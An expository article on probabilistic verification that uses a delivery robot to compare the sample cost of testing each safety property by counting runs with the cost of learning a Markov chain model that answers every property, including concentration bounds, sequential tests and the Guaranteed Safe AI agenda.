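# One learned world model or a separate test for each safety property: comparing the sampling costs

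## Two ways to check many safety properties

Probabilistic verification is the part of computer science that calculates how likely a system with random behavior is to do what its designers want or fear. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomized algorithms correct, and follows its spread to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. The classical method starts from a mathematical model of the system, which is often unavailable. Without one, an engineer with a list of safety questions can run the system many times and count how often each bad event happens, or she can use the runs to learn a model and compute every answer from it. For one question, counting needs far less data than learning a model. But the learned model can answer further questions without new runs, so with enough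 questions it may need fewer samples in total. The crossover is the number of questions at which learning needs no more samples than counting.

### A delivery robot

Take a delivery robot that works in one building. Its state is its place (depot, corridor, lift, ramp or front door) together with its battery level (empty, low, half or full), which makes 5 × 4 = 20 states. At each move it takes one of 4 actions: forward, back, wait or charge. What happens next is uncertain, because the wheels slip on the ramp, people fill the lift, and some moves drain more battery than others. A robot with an empty battery stays where it is. Every run starts at the depot with a full battery and lasts 10 moves. The owner wants to know how likely each of these is:

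- The battery runs out within 10 moves.
- The robot reaches the front door within 10 moves, without first being on the ramp with a low battery.
- The robot stands in the lift for three moves in a row at some point in the run.
- The battery drops to low and the robot does not get back to the depot in the next 4 moves.
- The robot reaches the front door eventually, with no limit on the number of moves.
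- Within 10 moves the robot gets into a dead end, meaning a state from which no possible sequence of moves leads back to the depot.

A property is a precise statement of this kind about the system's behavior, and the goal is to estimate or bound its probability. There are N properties, here 6. Engineers also ask about averages, such as the mean time to failure of a network (an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues), but probabilities are enough to compare the costs.

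### Chains, controllers and runs

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability for every possible next state. It assumes the Markov property, which means that the probability of moving to a state depends only on the present state (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). The robot has 20 states, so its chain is a 20-by-20 table of probabilities in which each row sums to 1. The assumption fails if, for example, the motor overheats after two climbs, because the next move then depends on the past. The engineer would then have to make motor temperature part of the state, and three temperature levels would turn 20 states into 60.

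The robot has a chain only once a controller determines which action it takes. A controller (called a policy in reinforcement learning) is a rule such as "at the depot, charge until full; anywhere else, go forward". Without one, the right description is a Markov decision process, which has one row of next-state probabilities for every pair of state and action. That makes 20 × 4 = 80 rows, or 1,600 entries. Choosing a controller cuts the 80 rows to 20. Even a controller that looks only at the current state has 4 options in each of 20 states, so there are 4²⁰ such controllers, about 1.1 trillion. Each has its own probability that the battery runs out within 10 moves, and an engineer who has not chosen a controller may want the highest probability under any of them.

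A run is one recorded execution, here 11 states with 10 actions between them. Under a fixed controller, the robot could produce up to 20¹⁰ different runs from its start state, roughly 10 trillion. Learning the table is attractive because its 400 entries determine the probability of each of these runs.

### Statements about runs and statements about futures

Engineers write properties in a temporal logic so that a program can check them and phrases like "back in time" have an exact meaning.

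A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) build LTL formulas from facts about the current state, "and", "not", and the operators X and U. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₁ holds until φ₂ does. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for "true U φ", and "always φ", written G φ, is short for "not F not φ". For example, F door means that the robot eventually reaches the front door, and ¬(ramp ∧ low) U door adds the condition about the ramp. A step limit such as "within 10 moves" can be written by repeating X. The probability of an LTL property is the probability that the chain produces a run that satisfies the formula.

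Computation tree logic (CTL) describes which futures are possible from each state by putting "for some future" (E) or "for every future" (A) in front of temporal operators. EF depot is true in a state if at least one possible continuation leads to the depot, and AG EF depot is true if that remains so wherever the robot goes. A single run is not enough to check AG EF depot, because a robot that has not returned after 10 moves may be stuck or may just be taking a long time, and its run can look the same in both cases.

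Plain CTL does not measure likelihood, so a transition that happens once in a million moves counts as possible just like one that happens every other move. As *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) describes it, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "some" and "every" with statements about probability, and its formulas apply to Markov chains. The robot's dead-end property combines possibility and probability, because it concerns the probability that a run reaches a state in which EF depot is false.

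### For each property, or for all of them

The owner asks for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The error ε is the largest gap she allows between the estimated and the true probability. If the battery has a 3% chance of running out, any estimate between 2% and 4% is acceptable. The failure chance δ is needed because no procedure can rule out an unrepresentative sample of runs. With δ = 0.05, if she repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 1 repetition in 20 would miss by more than ε. Because ε is an absolute error, a rare event with true probability 0.001 may be estimated as zero without breaking the guarantee. An owner who can tolerate only one dead battery in 10,000 runs therefore needs a far smaller ε.

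Checking several properties can give two different kinds of guarantee. Write p(φ) for the true probability of property φ and p̂(φ) for its estimate.

For every φ: Pr( |p̂(φ) − p(φ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Pr( for every φ: |p̂(φ) − p(φ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The promise "for each property, with probability 95%" is much weaker than the promise "with probability 95%, for all properties". With 100 properties, the first allows five wrong estimates on average, and nobody can tell which ones are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 estimates are right can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. The second promise, called a uniform guarantee, makes that chance at least 95%. An engineer who signs off a robot because every property on the list came out acceptable needs a uniform guarantee.

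For a finite list, she can get it from the union bound, which caps the chance that any of N checks errs at the sum of their separate chances. If she allows each of 100 checks a failure chance of 0.05/100 = 0.0005, the sum is still 0.05. For the robot's six properties, she can allow about 0.0083 each. The bound holds even if the checks are not independent, so the engineer can collect fresh runs for each property or check them all on one shared set. The stricter δ adds relatively few runs because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

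Dividing δ by N requires knowing N in advance, and it doesn't work for very large classes of properties. Every set of 10-move runs defines a property ("the run is one of these"), so this small robot can have up to 2 to the power of 10 trillion such properties, and dividing δ by that number gives no useful guarantee. A uniform guarantee over a class that large needs another source, and an accurate model is the obvious candidate.

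### Counting runs

Statistical model checking is the formal name for the counting route. The engineer turns the property into a yes-or-no check on a finished run. She works out from ε and δ how many runs she needs, has the robot make that many independent runs, and divides the number of yeses by the total. If the battery dies in 600 of 20,000 runs, her estimate is 0.03. A related procedure only decides whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Legay and Delahaye describe sequential tests of this kind, which stop as soon as the runs so far are enough to decide.

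The method only requires a system that can be run. This can be a physical robot, a simulator or a closed piece of software, and it can have infinitely many states. Legay and Delahaye require the Markov property only when one probability statement is nested inside another. Because runs are finite, "reaches the front door eventually" is hard to check, since a robot that has not arrived after 10 moves might arrive on the fortieth. The method also doesn't work while the choice of action is still open, so the engineer must fix a controller before she samples. If she later changes the controller, her counts no longer apply to the robot.

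### Learning the table

The other method counts transitions in the same kind of recordings. Suppose that under its controller the robot leaves the state "corridor, half" 2,000 times and lands in "lift, half" 1,300 of those times. The engineer enters 1,300/2,000 = 0.65 in the table's cell for that transition. When she has filled in all 20 rows, she gives the table to a probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm that computes the probability that a chain satisfies a property.

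For the battery property the computation runs backward from the end. Let p_k(s) be the probability that the battery runs out within k moves from state s. It is 1 in every state with an empty battery. In the other states p₀(s) is 0, and for each further move

p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum goes over all next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the table entry. Ten passes of at most 400 multiplications each give the answer for all 20 start states at once. With the 80-row table of the Markov decision process, the engineer computes the same sum for each of the four actions and keeps the largest. The result is the worst probability that any controller could cause, and she never has to go through the trillion controllers one by one. The unlimited front-door property, so awkward for counting, becomes a set of linear equations.

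But small errors in the table build up along a run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest version of the arithmetic. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. For 10 moves and e = 0.01, that is 0.904, so a 1% error per move may become nearly 10% by the end of the run. To hold the total to 1%, the engineer needs e of about 0.001. In the worst case, then, the table has to be ten times as accurate as the answers she wants from it, which is the first reason the model takes many samples to learn, however few properties she checks.

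The robot's owner also has an easier problem because she knows what the states are. Wang and colleagues study the harder case, in which the learner sees only a stream of observations. Their learner arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges nodes whose futures look alike, assuming they are the same hidden state. Merging too many nodes combines states that behave differently, while merging too few leaves each state with only a handful of observations.

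### Samples, computing time and human effort

The sampling cost of a method is the amount of data it needs from the robot. If one run takes two minutes, 20,000 runs take about 28 days without a break, and a faster computer would not shorten that. Some theorems state the sampling cost in runs and others in single moves. If each run has 10 moves, 20,000 runs become 200,000 samples, so a reader who confuses the two units can be off by a factor of ten. An engineer who has only an archive of old runs, and cannot collect more, must accept whatever accuracy those runs support.

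Computing time hardly matters at this size, but it can matter a great deal for bigger systems. Here, checking six properties on 20,000 runs takes about a million elementary steps, and the backward computation takes 4,000 multiplications. Legay and Delahaye note that the time for statistical model checking does not depend on the number of states, and the work spreads easily over many machines. Computing from a model takes time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and, by the standard method that Wang and colleagues cite, doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula. Kwiatkowska and colleagues still mention Markov chains of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, which were tractable because of their regular structure. But analysts derived those chains from a protocol specification, and estimating a table of that size entry by entry from samples would be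 much harder. When Wang and colleagues gave both routes the same time limit, they found that learning might be less effective than counting, but this does not settle which route needs fewer runs.

Both routes also take human work, because someone has to write the properties down precisely. Wang and colleagues say that modeling a system by hand is slow and error-prone, which is a reason to learn the model instead. Learning removes most of that work, though someone still has to decide what to include in the state, such as motor temperature. For a physical system like the robot, the choice between the routes usually depends on how many samples each one needs.

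### Who wants a reusable model

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, are the keenest advocates of a reusable model for safety checks. They want AI systems to come with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects the world), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit by anyone, that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They argue that testing alone cannot give strong enough assurance, because test results carry over only if deployment resembles the test. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, and then human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. This argument supports a model learned from runs less than it first seems to, because a table estimated in summer is as wrong about an icy ramp as a count made in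 summer. They reply that a model makes its assumptions explicit and can represent its own uncertainty. This reply has some merit, because when the ice comes, the engineer with a table can relearn the four ramp rows and recompute everything, while the engineer with six counts has to start again.

The best-known attempt to fund this agenda has since changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59m. The programme's original aim, set out in early 2024, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund specialized machine-learning work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the needed skills soon.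 His successor, Ammann, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She moves £18m from that work into tools for formal modeling and proof, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22m, and the agency has abandoned a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects of that kind will run to their scheduled end. A smaller open call, listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, closes on 31 October 2026.

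Ammann keeps the formal models and the specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, and she hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later. But the shift to software affects how much sampling is needed. A programmer can learn much of a program's behavior by reading its code, so a model of software may need few samples or none. How often wheels slip on a ramp, by contrast, has to be measured. ARIA has postponed most of the systems whose models must come from data.

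## What it costs to test properties on sampled runs

The number of runs an engineer needs to record to test the delivery robot by counting depends on the error ε and the failure chance δ, but not on the number of states. If the properties share runs, it depends only weakly on the number of properties.

### One property

Suppose she makes n independent runs and writes down 1 for each run in which the battery runs out and 0 for every other run, so that her estimate p̂ is the average of these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true probability p:

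Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The proof first bounds the probability that p̂ is too high by at least ε. For any λ > 0, this happens exactly when exp(λn(p̂ − p)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least c > 0 is at most its mean divided by c. Because the runs are independent, the mean of exp(λn(p̂ − p)) is a product of n equal factors, one per run, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

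Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs, or about 26 days at two minutes per run. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs. Reducing δ tenfold to 0.005, with ε still at 0.01, adds only 11,513 runs.

The number of states does not appear because the proof uses only a list of independent zeros and ones. Each run yields one such number, whether the robot has 20 states or 20 million. The engineer may learn almost nothing about a state that the robot enters once in 100,000 runs, but that state can change the answer by at most 0.00001. A bigger system can still make each run longer or slower.

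Hoeffding's count is also higher than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare it with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a bound on it. With the same ε and δ, that interval requires 9,701 runs in the worst case, when half the runs satisfy the property. They advise against using Hoeffding's count to estimate probabilities. It remains useful for planning, because its formula shows how the number of runs grows with the number of properties.

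### Many properties

For N properties the engineer gives each check a failure chance of δ/N, as the union bound allows. If she checks them all on shared runs, she needs

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

If she collects fresh runs for each property, she needs N times as many. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the totals are:

| Properties | Shared runs | Fresh runs for each property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
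| 10 | 29,958 | 299,580 |
| 100 | 41,471 | 4.15 million |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 | 87.5 billion |

Doubling the number of properties tested on shared runs adds 3,466 runs, whether the number goes from 1 to 2 or from 500,000 to a million. At two minutes per run, testing 100 properties takes 58 days on shared runs and almost 16 years on fresh runs. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, 100 properties need roughly 30,400 shared runs (by a normal approximation), so the saving over Hoeffding shrinks from 47% to 27%.

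Fresh runs give the engineer very little for this money. They make the errors for different properties independent, so she can replace the union bound with an exact calculation, but for 100 properties that saves only 127 of the 41,471 runs per property. She has good reason to collect them if a property concerns another controller or start state, or if she chose it after looking at the data. She may also have to collect them if she kept only the counts and deleted the recordings, so anyone who expects further questions should store every run in full.

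### Properties that should never fail

Often she doesn't need an estimate. She expects that the robot will never stand in the lift for three moves in a row, and she wants to show that it does so in at most 1% of runs. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ/N gives

n = ln(N/δ) / ε.

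Testing one property takes about 300 runs, and testing 100 properties takes about 760. With probability at least 95%, every property that shows no failure in 760 shared runs has a failure probability of at most 0.01. The number of runs grows with 1/ε, where ε is the highest failure probability allowed, while estimating the probability to within ε takes a number of runs that grows with 1/ε². The advantage over estimation therefore increases as the requirement gets stricter. Showing that the battery dies in at most 1 run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a dead battery, while estimating the same probability to within 0.0001 takes 184 million runs by Hoeffding's formula.

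Good systems often fail this test. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001, ten times better than the requirement, still has a 53% chance of at least one failure in 760 runs. The engineer must not repeat the test until the robot passes, because even a bad robot will eventually pass after enough attempts. She can instead decide beforehand to tolerate one failure per property, which raises the number of runs needed for 100 properties from 760 to about 1,000.

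### When the union bound asks for too much

The union bound is exact only if no two checks ever err together, and checks on shared runs often do. For example, a sample with too many runs over a slippery ramp distorts the estimates of every property that involves the ramp. In the extreme case of 100 differently worded copies of one property, 18,445 runs are enough, but the union bound requires 41,471. For 100 properties, the union bound can overstate the number of runs needed by at most this factor of 2.25, because the number it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties.

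For some families of overlapping properties there is a theorem that removes the waste. Take "the battery runs out within k moves" for k from 1 to 10. These are ten properties, and the union bound asks for 29,958 runs. But they are all statements about one number, the move at which the battery runs out. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the observed and the true distribution of such a number, over all thresholds at once:

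Pr( largest gap over all thresholds > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side is the same as for a single property, so 18,445 runs are enough for all ten values of k. They would be enough for a thousand values if the runs were long enough. Budde and colleagues recommend this inequality for estimating average rewards from a fixed number of runs, and say that statistical model checkers had not used it before.

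The engineer can also drop the union bound if her only decision is whether to accept the whole list. Suppose she signs off the robot only if all N tests pass, and each test wrongly passes a bad property with probability at most 5%. If the robot violates a requirement, she can sign it off only if the test of that requirement is wrong, so the chance of a wrong sign-off is at most 5% for any N. At ε = 0.01, 300 runs without a failure are therefore enough to accept 100 properties. She needs 760 runs to certify the properties with no failures when others on the list show failures, because accepting some properties and rejecting others requires a uniform guarantee. Reporting the separate probabilities also requires one.

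The chance of wrongly rejecting a good robot grows with the number of properties tested, and is at most the sum of the separate tests' chances of wrongly rejecting. For example, two independent tests that each reject a property that holds 5% of the time will together reject a good robot 9.75% of the time. Legay and Delahaye give a theorem on such conjunctions, drawn from Håkan Younes's doctoral thesis, that bounds this chance by the smallest of the separate chances, which the example shows is wrong.

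### Stopping early

Hoeffding's formula assumes the worst case, a probability near 1/2. Rare events vary less from sample to sample, and a bound by Massart makes use of this. For p below 1/2 and ε below p, it replaces Hoeffding's count for one property with

n = 2 · ln(2/δ) · (p + ε/3) · (1 − p − ε/3) / ε².

If the battery runs out with probability 0.03, this gives about 2,400 runs instead of 18,445. But the formula contains p, the probability the engineer is trying to find.

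She could compute a 95% confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it extends no more than ε to either side of the estimate, but for some values of p the estimate would then miss p by more than ε more than 5% of the time. This happens because the runs that shorten the interval also tend to push the estimate away from p. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, tried this procedure 200 times for each of several probabilities and found that only 94% of the estimates were within ε when p was 0.02. With 200 repetitions, that shortfall could easily be chance, but Budde and colleagues calculated the success rate directly from the binomial distribution and found that it does fall below the intended level for some p.

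Chen's algorithm puts the current estimate into a version of Massart's bound. The engineer keeps sampling until

n ≥ (2 · ln(2/δ) / ε²) · [ 1/4 − ( |p̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3 )² ].

With p̂ = 0.03 she stops after about 2,600 runs. In experiments by Jegourel and colleagues, the rule took an average of 1,900 runs for p = 0.02, 7,035 for p = 0.1 and 18,444 for p = 0.5, and it kept the error within ε in at least 98% of the repetitions. But nobody has proved that it always does. According to Budde and colleagues, the known proof covers errors in only one direction, and only for probabilities away from 1/2.

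Jegourel and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. After each run, their algorithm computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for p using a small part of δ, then puts the end of the interval nearest to 1/2 into Massart's bound with the rest of δ. The algorithm took 2,064 runs on average for p = 0.02, slightly more than Chen's. For a computer cluster that fails with probability of about 0.0005, with ε = 0.0001, it took 462,077 runs, where Hoeffding's formula requires 184 million. They present the rule as rigorous, but their theorem bounds the error after a given number of runs, while the algorithm's number of runs depends on the results.

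A two-step version avoids that problem. Suppose the engineer first makes 1,000 runs, and the battery runs out in 30 of them. The upper end of the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval is then below 0.05, and this step errs with probability at most 0.01. She puts p = 0.05 and the remaining δ of 0.04 into Massart's formula, gets 3,950, and makes that many new runs. She uses 4,950 runs in total, about half of the 9,701 she would need without the first step, and the guarantee holds. The reduction is smaller for a long list of properties, because shared runs have to continue until the property with a probability nearest to 1/2 is finished. If the robot reaches the front door in about half of its runs, that property alone determines the number of runs.

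If she only needs to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold, Wald's sequential probability ratio test takes even fewer runs. Suppose it is acceptable for the battery to run out in 2% of runs but not in 4%, and either verdict will do in between. She starts with the number 1, doubles it each time the battery runs out (0.04/0.02 = 2), and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 after every other run. She rejects the robot when the number reaches 19 and accepts it when the number falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chances of rejecting a robot at 2% and accepting one at 4% to about 5% each. She can accept the robot after 143 runs if the battery never runs out, and if the true probability is 2%, the test takes about 420 runs on average.

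For a rare event, an engineer may prefer an estimate within 10% of the true value. Jegourel and colleagues describe a rule of Watanabe's under which she samples until she has seen more than 3(1 + ε)/ε² · ln(2/δ) failures, where ε is now the relative error. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,220 failures. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, she needs about 1.2 million runs.

Readers of an existing test report should check which method the software used. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Of the 10 tools that estimate a probability to a requested precision, only 2 used a method with a proven guarantee, and both used Hoeffding's count. Most of the others relied on the normal distribution, which can fail badly for rare events. In one of their examples, the average depends entirely on an outcome that occurs once in 1,000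 runs. After 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs missed the rare outcome and so produced an interval of zero width.

### What recorded runs cannot settle

All these counts assume that each finished run gives a clear yes or no. That assumption easily fails for the property about getting back to the depot within 4 moves of a low battery. If the battery drops to low at move 8, a 10-move recording ends before the 4 moves are over. The engineer has to record 14 moves, or count the undecided runs as failures and accept a failure count that is too high.

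She also can't extend her results to longer runs. Two robots may behave identically for 10 moves and differently afterward, so she can't answer a question about 20 moves from any number of 10-move recordings alone. She can answer it if she assumes the Markov property and chains together transitions from different runs, but then she is learning a model.

Testing a property from another start state is similarly difficult, because every run starts at the depot. Under the Markov property, if a run is at "ramp, half" after 3 moves, its remaining moves can be used as a 7-move run from that state. But if only 1% of 41,471 runs are there after 3 moves, she has 415 such runs, and Hoeffding's formula gives an error of almost 0.07 for a single property.

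Even complete recordings can be useless for testing a new controller. If the old controller always charged the robot to full before it left the depot, the recordings don't show what happens when it leaves half charged. The engineer then has to record a full new set of runs with the new controller.

Some engineers cannot record new runs. In *Statistical model checking of black-box probabilistic systems* (2004), Sen, Viswanathan and Agha studied deployed systems that an analyst can observe but not control. When the number of runs is fixed, the engineer can solve Hoeffding's formula for the error ε. With 5,000 runs, the engineer can estimate one probability to within 0.019, or 100 probabilities to within 0.029 each. Sen and colleagues proposed a method for deciding whether a property meets its threshold. According to Legay and Delahaye, Younes later showed that it was incorrect and proposed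 another.

Nested probability statements require a separate experiment inside each run. An example is "with probability at least 0.9, the robot stays in states from which it has at least a 95% chance of getting back to the depot within 4 moves". No single run shows whether a state meets the inner condition. The engineer would have to start new runs from every state the robot visits and allow for errors in these inner tests when she evaluates the outer one. Legay and Delahaye report that in practice the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of tests. In a system with 20 states, she can test each state once and reuse the result, but she must be able to put the robot into all 20 states, and the number of samples then grows with the number of states.

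Properties without a time limit are the hardest to test. The share of runs that reach the front door within 10 moves gives a lower bound on the probability of ever reaching it. For an upper bound, the engineer has to know that some of the other runs will never get there. This is easy to tell when the battery is dead, because the robot then stays where it is. Budde and colleagues note that most standard benchmark models are just as easy, because their traps consist of a single state. A robot that circles forever between the corridor and the lift is harder to recognize. The dead-end property poses the same problem.

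The usual remedy assumes a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose the bound is 0.01. If the robot has left each state in a group 920 times without leaving the group, the chance that it would have missed a given exit is at most 0.99⁹²⁰, about 1 in 10,000. The engineer can then treat the group as a trap, after setting aside part of δ for such mistakes. When the system is a program or a formal model, she can often read the bound directly from it. For wheels on a ramp she has to guess, and a slip that happens once in a million moves would make a guess of 0.01 wrong. This method also needs runs far longer than 10 moves.

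Other remedies also require knowledge about the system. Some assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, or how quickly the chain forgets its starting state. Another approach, which Legay and Delahaye call extremely slow, adds extra probabilities to the model. An engineer can also calculate a safe run length from the number of states and the smallest transition probability, but the result is too large to be useful in practice. Budde and colleagues calculate it for average totals, such as the mean number of moves to a goal. For a chain of 5 states with a smallest probability of 0.05, runs would have to continue for more than 100 million blocks of 5 moves to ensure that stopping there changes the mean by less than one move. Detecting traps during the run is more practical, but it requires storing the visited states, and that set can be as large as the system itself.

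## What it costs to learn a model accurate for every property

Testing one property of the delivery robot takes 18,445 runs, or 184,450 moves. Learning its table well enough to answer every question about a 10-move run takes tens of millions of moves by the standard bounds. The number of properties accounts for little of the difference.

### One row of the table

Each row of the table is a probability distribution over next states. Suppose the robot can go from "corridor, half" to k = 3 states, with true probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and the engineer estimates 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09. The summed error of this row is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that, after n independent moves out of a state,

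Pr( summed error ≥ x ) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−n·x²/2).

The proof is a union bound over events, where an event is any group of next states, such as "lift or ramp". There are 2^k groups, but the bound omits the empty group and the full one because their probabilities are always 0 and 1. The true and estimated rows both sum to 1, so the engineer's overestimates and underestimates have equal totals. The group of all overestimated states therefore has an error of exactly half the summed error, and no group has a larger one. If the summed error is at least x, her estimate for some event must be too high by at least x/2. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of this to exp(−2n(x/2)²) = exp(−nx²/2) for each event, and adding these bounds over all the events gives the result.

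So the uniform guarantee for a row is nothing more than testing on shared samples, with every possible event on the list. Setting x = 2ε, so that every event is within ε, and solving for n gives

n = ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / (2ε²).

This is the earlier formula for N properties on shared runs, with 2N = 2^k − 2. An event and its complement count as one property because their errors have the same size. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one event takes 18,445 moves, all events over 3 next states take 23,938, and all of the roughly one million events over 20 next states take 84,293. For large k, the number of moves grows in proportion to k, and no other method avoids this growth in the worst case.

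If the engineer applied the same bound to whole runs, treating each of the 20¹⁰ possible runs as one outcome, she would need to sample about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ runs. The Markov property makes this unnecessary, because she only has to learn 20 short rows of transition probabilities and can multiply their entries to get the probability of a run.

### From one move to a whole run

Let d be the largest error of any event in any row. Suppose the real robot and its model both start at the depot, and we draw their moves jointly so that they go to the same next state as often as their two rows allow. While they are in the same state, each move takes them to different states with probability at most d, so the chance that they ever separate over H moves is at most Hd. If they never separate, they produce the same run, and every property is true of both or of neither. The model's error is therefore at most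 Hd for every property of an H-move run.

To keep this below ε, the engineer needs d ≤ ε/H. She also has to divide δ among the S rows, so each state needs

n = H² · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ) / (2ε²)

moves. This assumes sampling on request, which means that she can put the robot into any state and watch its next move. If every state can follow every other, she needs 9.9 million moves per state and about 199 million in total. With 3 possible next states each, she needs 3.9 million per state and 78 million in total. At 12 seconds per move, 78 million moves take about 30 years.

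Learning the model takes 78 million samples, about 4,200 times the 18,445 needed for a single yes-or-no question. That ratio is the product of three factors: 100 from the build-up of errors over 10 moves, 20 from having 20 rows to learn, and only 2.1 from covering every event in every row.

The factor of H² is also the weakest part of the bound, because it assumes that the errors of all ten moves push in the same direction. The engineer can do better with relative entropy, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all outcomes with true probability p and estimate q. The relative entropies of the moves add up along a run, and by Pinsker's inequality the error of any event is at most the square root of half the total. If she knows the k possible next states and adds 1 to each count, the average relative entropy of a row is at most (k − 1)/n. For the whole run it is at most H(k − 1)/n, and Markov's inequality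 then gives

n = H(k − 1) / (2δε²).

With k = 3 and 10-move runs, this formula gives 2 million moves per state, or 40 million in total. The count grows with H instead of H², so for 100-move runs it is 20 million per state, compared with 389 million from the first formula. But this formula has 1/δ where the first has a logarithm, and with k = 20 and 10-move runs it gives a higher count than the first. Both formulas are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be well below either.

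### What the engineer already knows

Knowledge of the system can cut these numbers more than any improvement in the bounds. By the H² formula, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| What the engineer knows beforehand | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the 20 states | 199 million |
| Each state has at most 3 possible next states | 78 million |
| Also, a robot with an empty battery stays where it is | 56 million |
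| Everything except one slip probability, which can matter on all 10 moves | 1.8 million |
| The same, but the robot makes at most 3 moves on the ramp | 166,000 |

In the last two cases, wheel slip on the ramp is the only unknown, and it has the same probability at every battery level. She needs m² · ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) moves on the ramp regardless of the number of states, where m is the largest number of ramp moves in a run. With m = 3, she can answer every question about a 10-move run with fewer moves than Hoeffding's count requires to test one property. But if the wheels slip more when the battery is low, the pooled estimate stays wrong however much data she collects.

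### Learning from ordinary runs

Few engineers can put a robot into any state they like. If all the runs start from the depot, an engineer has to wait for the robot to reach each state on its own. For a state that appears once in 1,000 runs, collecting 3.9 million visits would take 3.9 billion runs.

She doesn't need them for properties of 10-move runs from the depot. As with counting, such a rare state can change the answer by at most 0.001. The error for any such property is at most the sum, over all states, of the state's expected visits per run times the error of its row. States with few visits have less accurate rows, but those errors get less weight in the sum. If each state gets about its expected number of visits, this calculation gives 7.8 million runs for k = 3, or 78 million moves, the same total as with sampling on request.

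Rare states do increase the number of samples needed if the owner also asks what happens from those states. The same is true for properties without a time limit, because a robot that runs forever may eventually visit a rare state. For data from one long run, *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the number of samples necessarily depends on the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) finds a similar trade-off between the amount of data and the speed of this fading for recordings in which a controller chose the actions, including controllers that change over time.

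### No table is accurate for every LTL formula

All of this assumes a fixed number of moves, H. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) proves that without a fixed H, no learning method can use a finite set of runs to estimate the probability of every LTL formula to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The proof needs only one wrong entry in the table, and constructs a sequence of formulas that magnify the error.

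Suppose someone tosses a fair coin many times and estimates the probability of heads as 0.501. Consider the property "more than 50.05% of the first 4 million tosses are heads". A fair coin gives 2 million heads on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so it exceeds the threshold of 2,002,000 with probability 2.3%. The estimated coin gives 2,004,000 heads on average and exceeds the threshold with probability 97.7%. Because the property concerns a finite number of tosses, LTL can express it, though the formula would be enormous. A more accurate but still inexact estimate would have the same problem with a longer formula.

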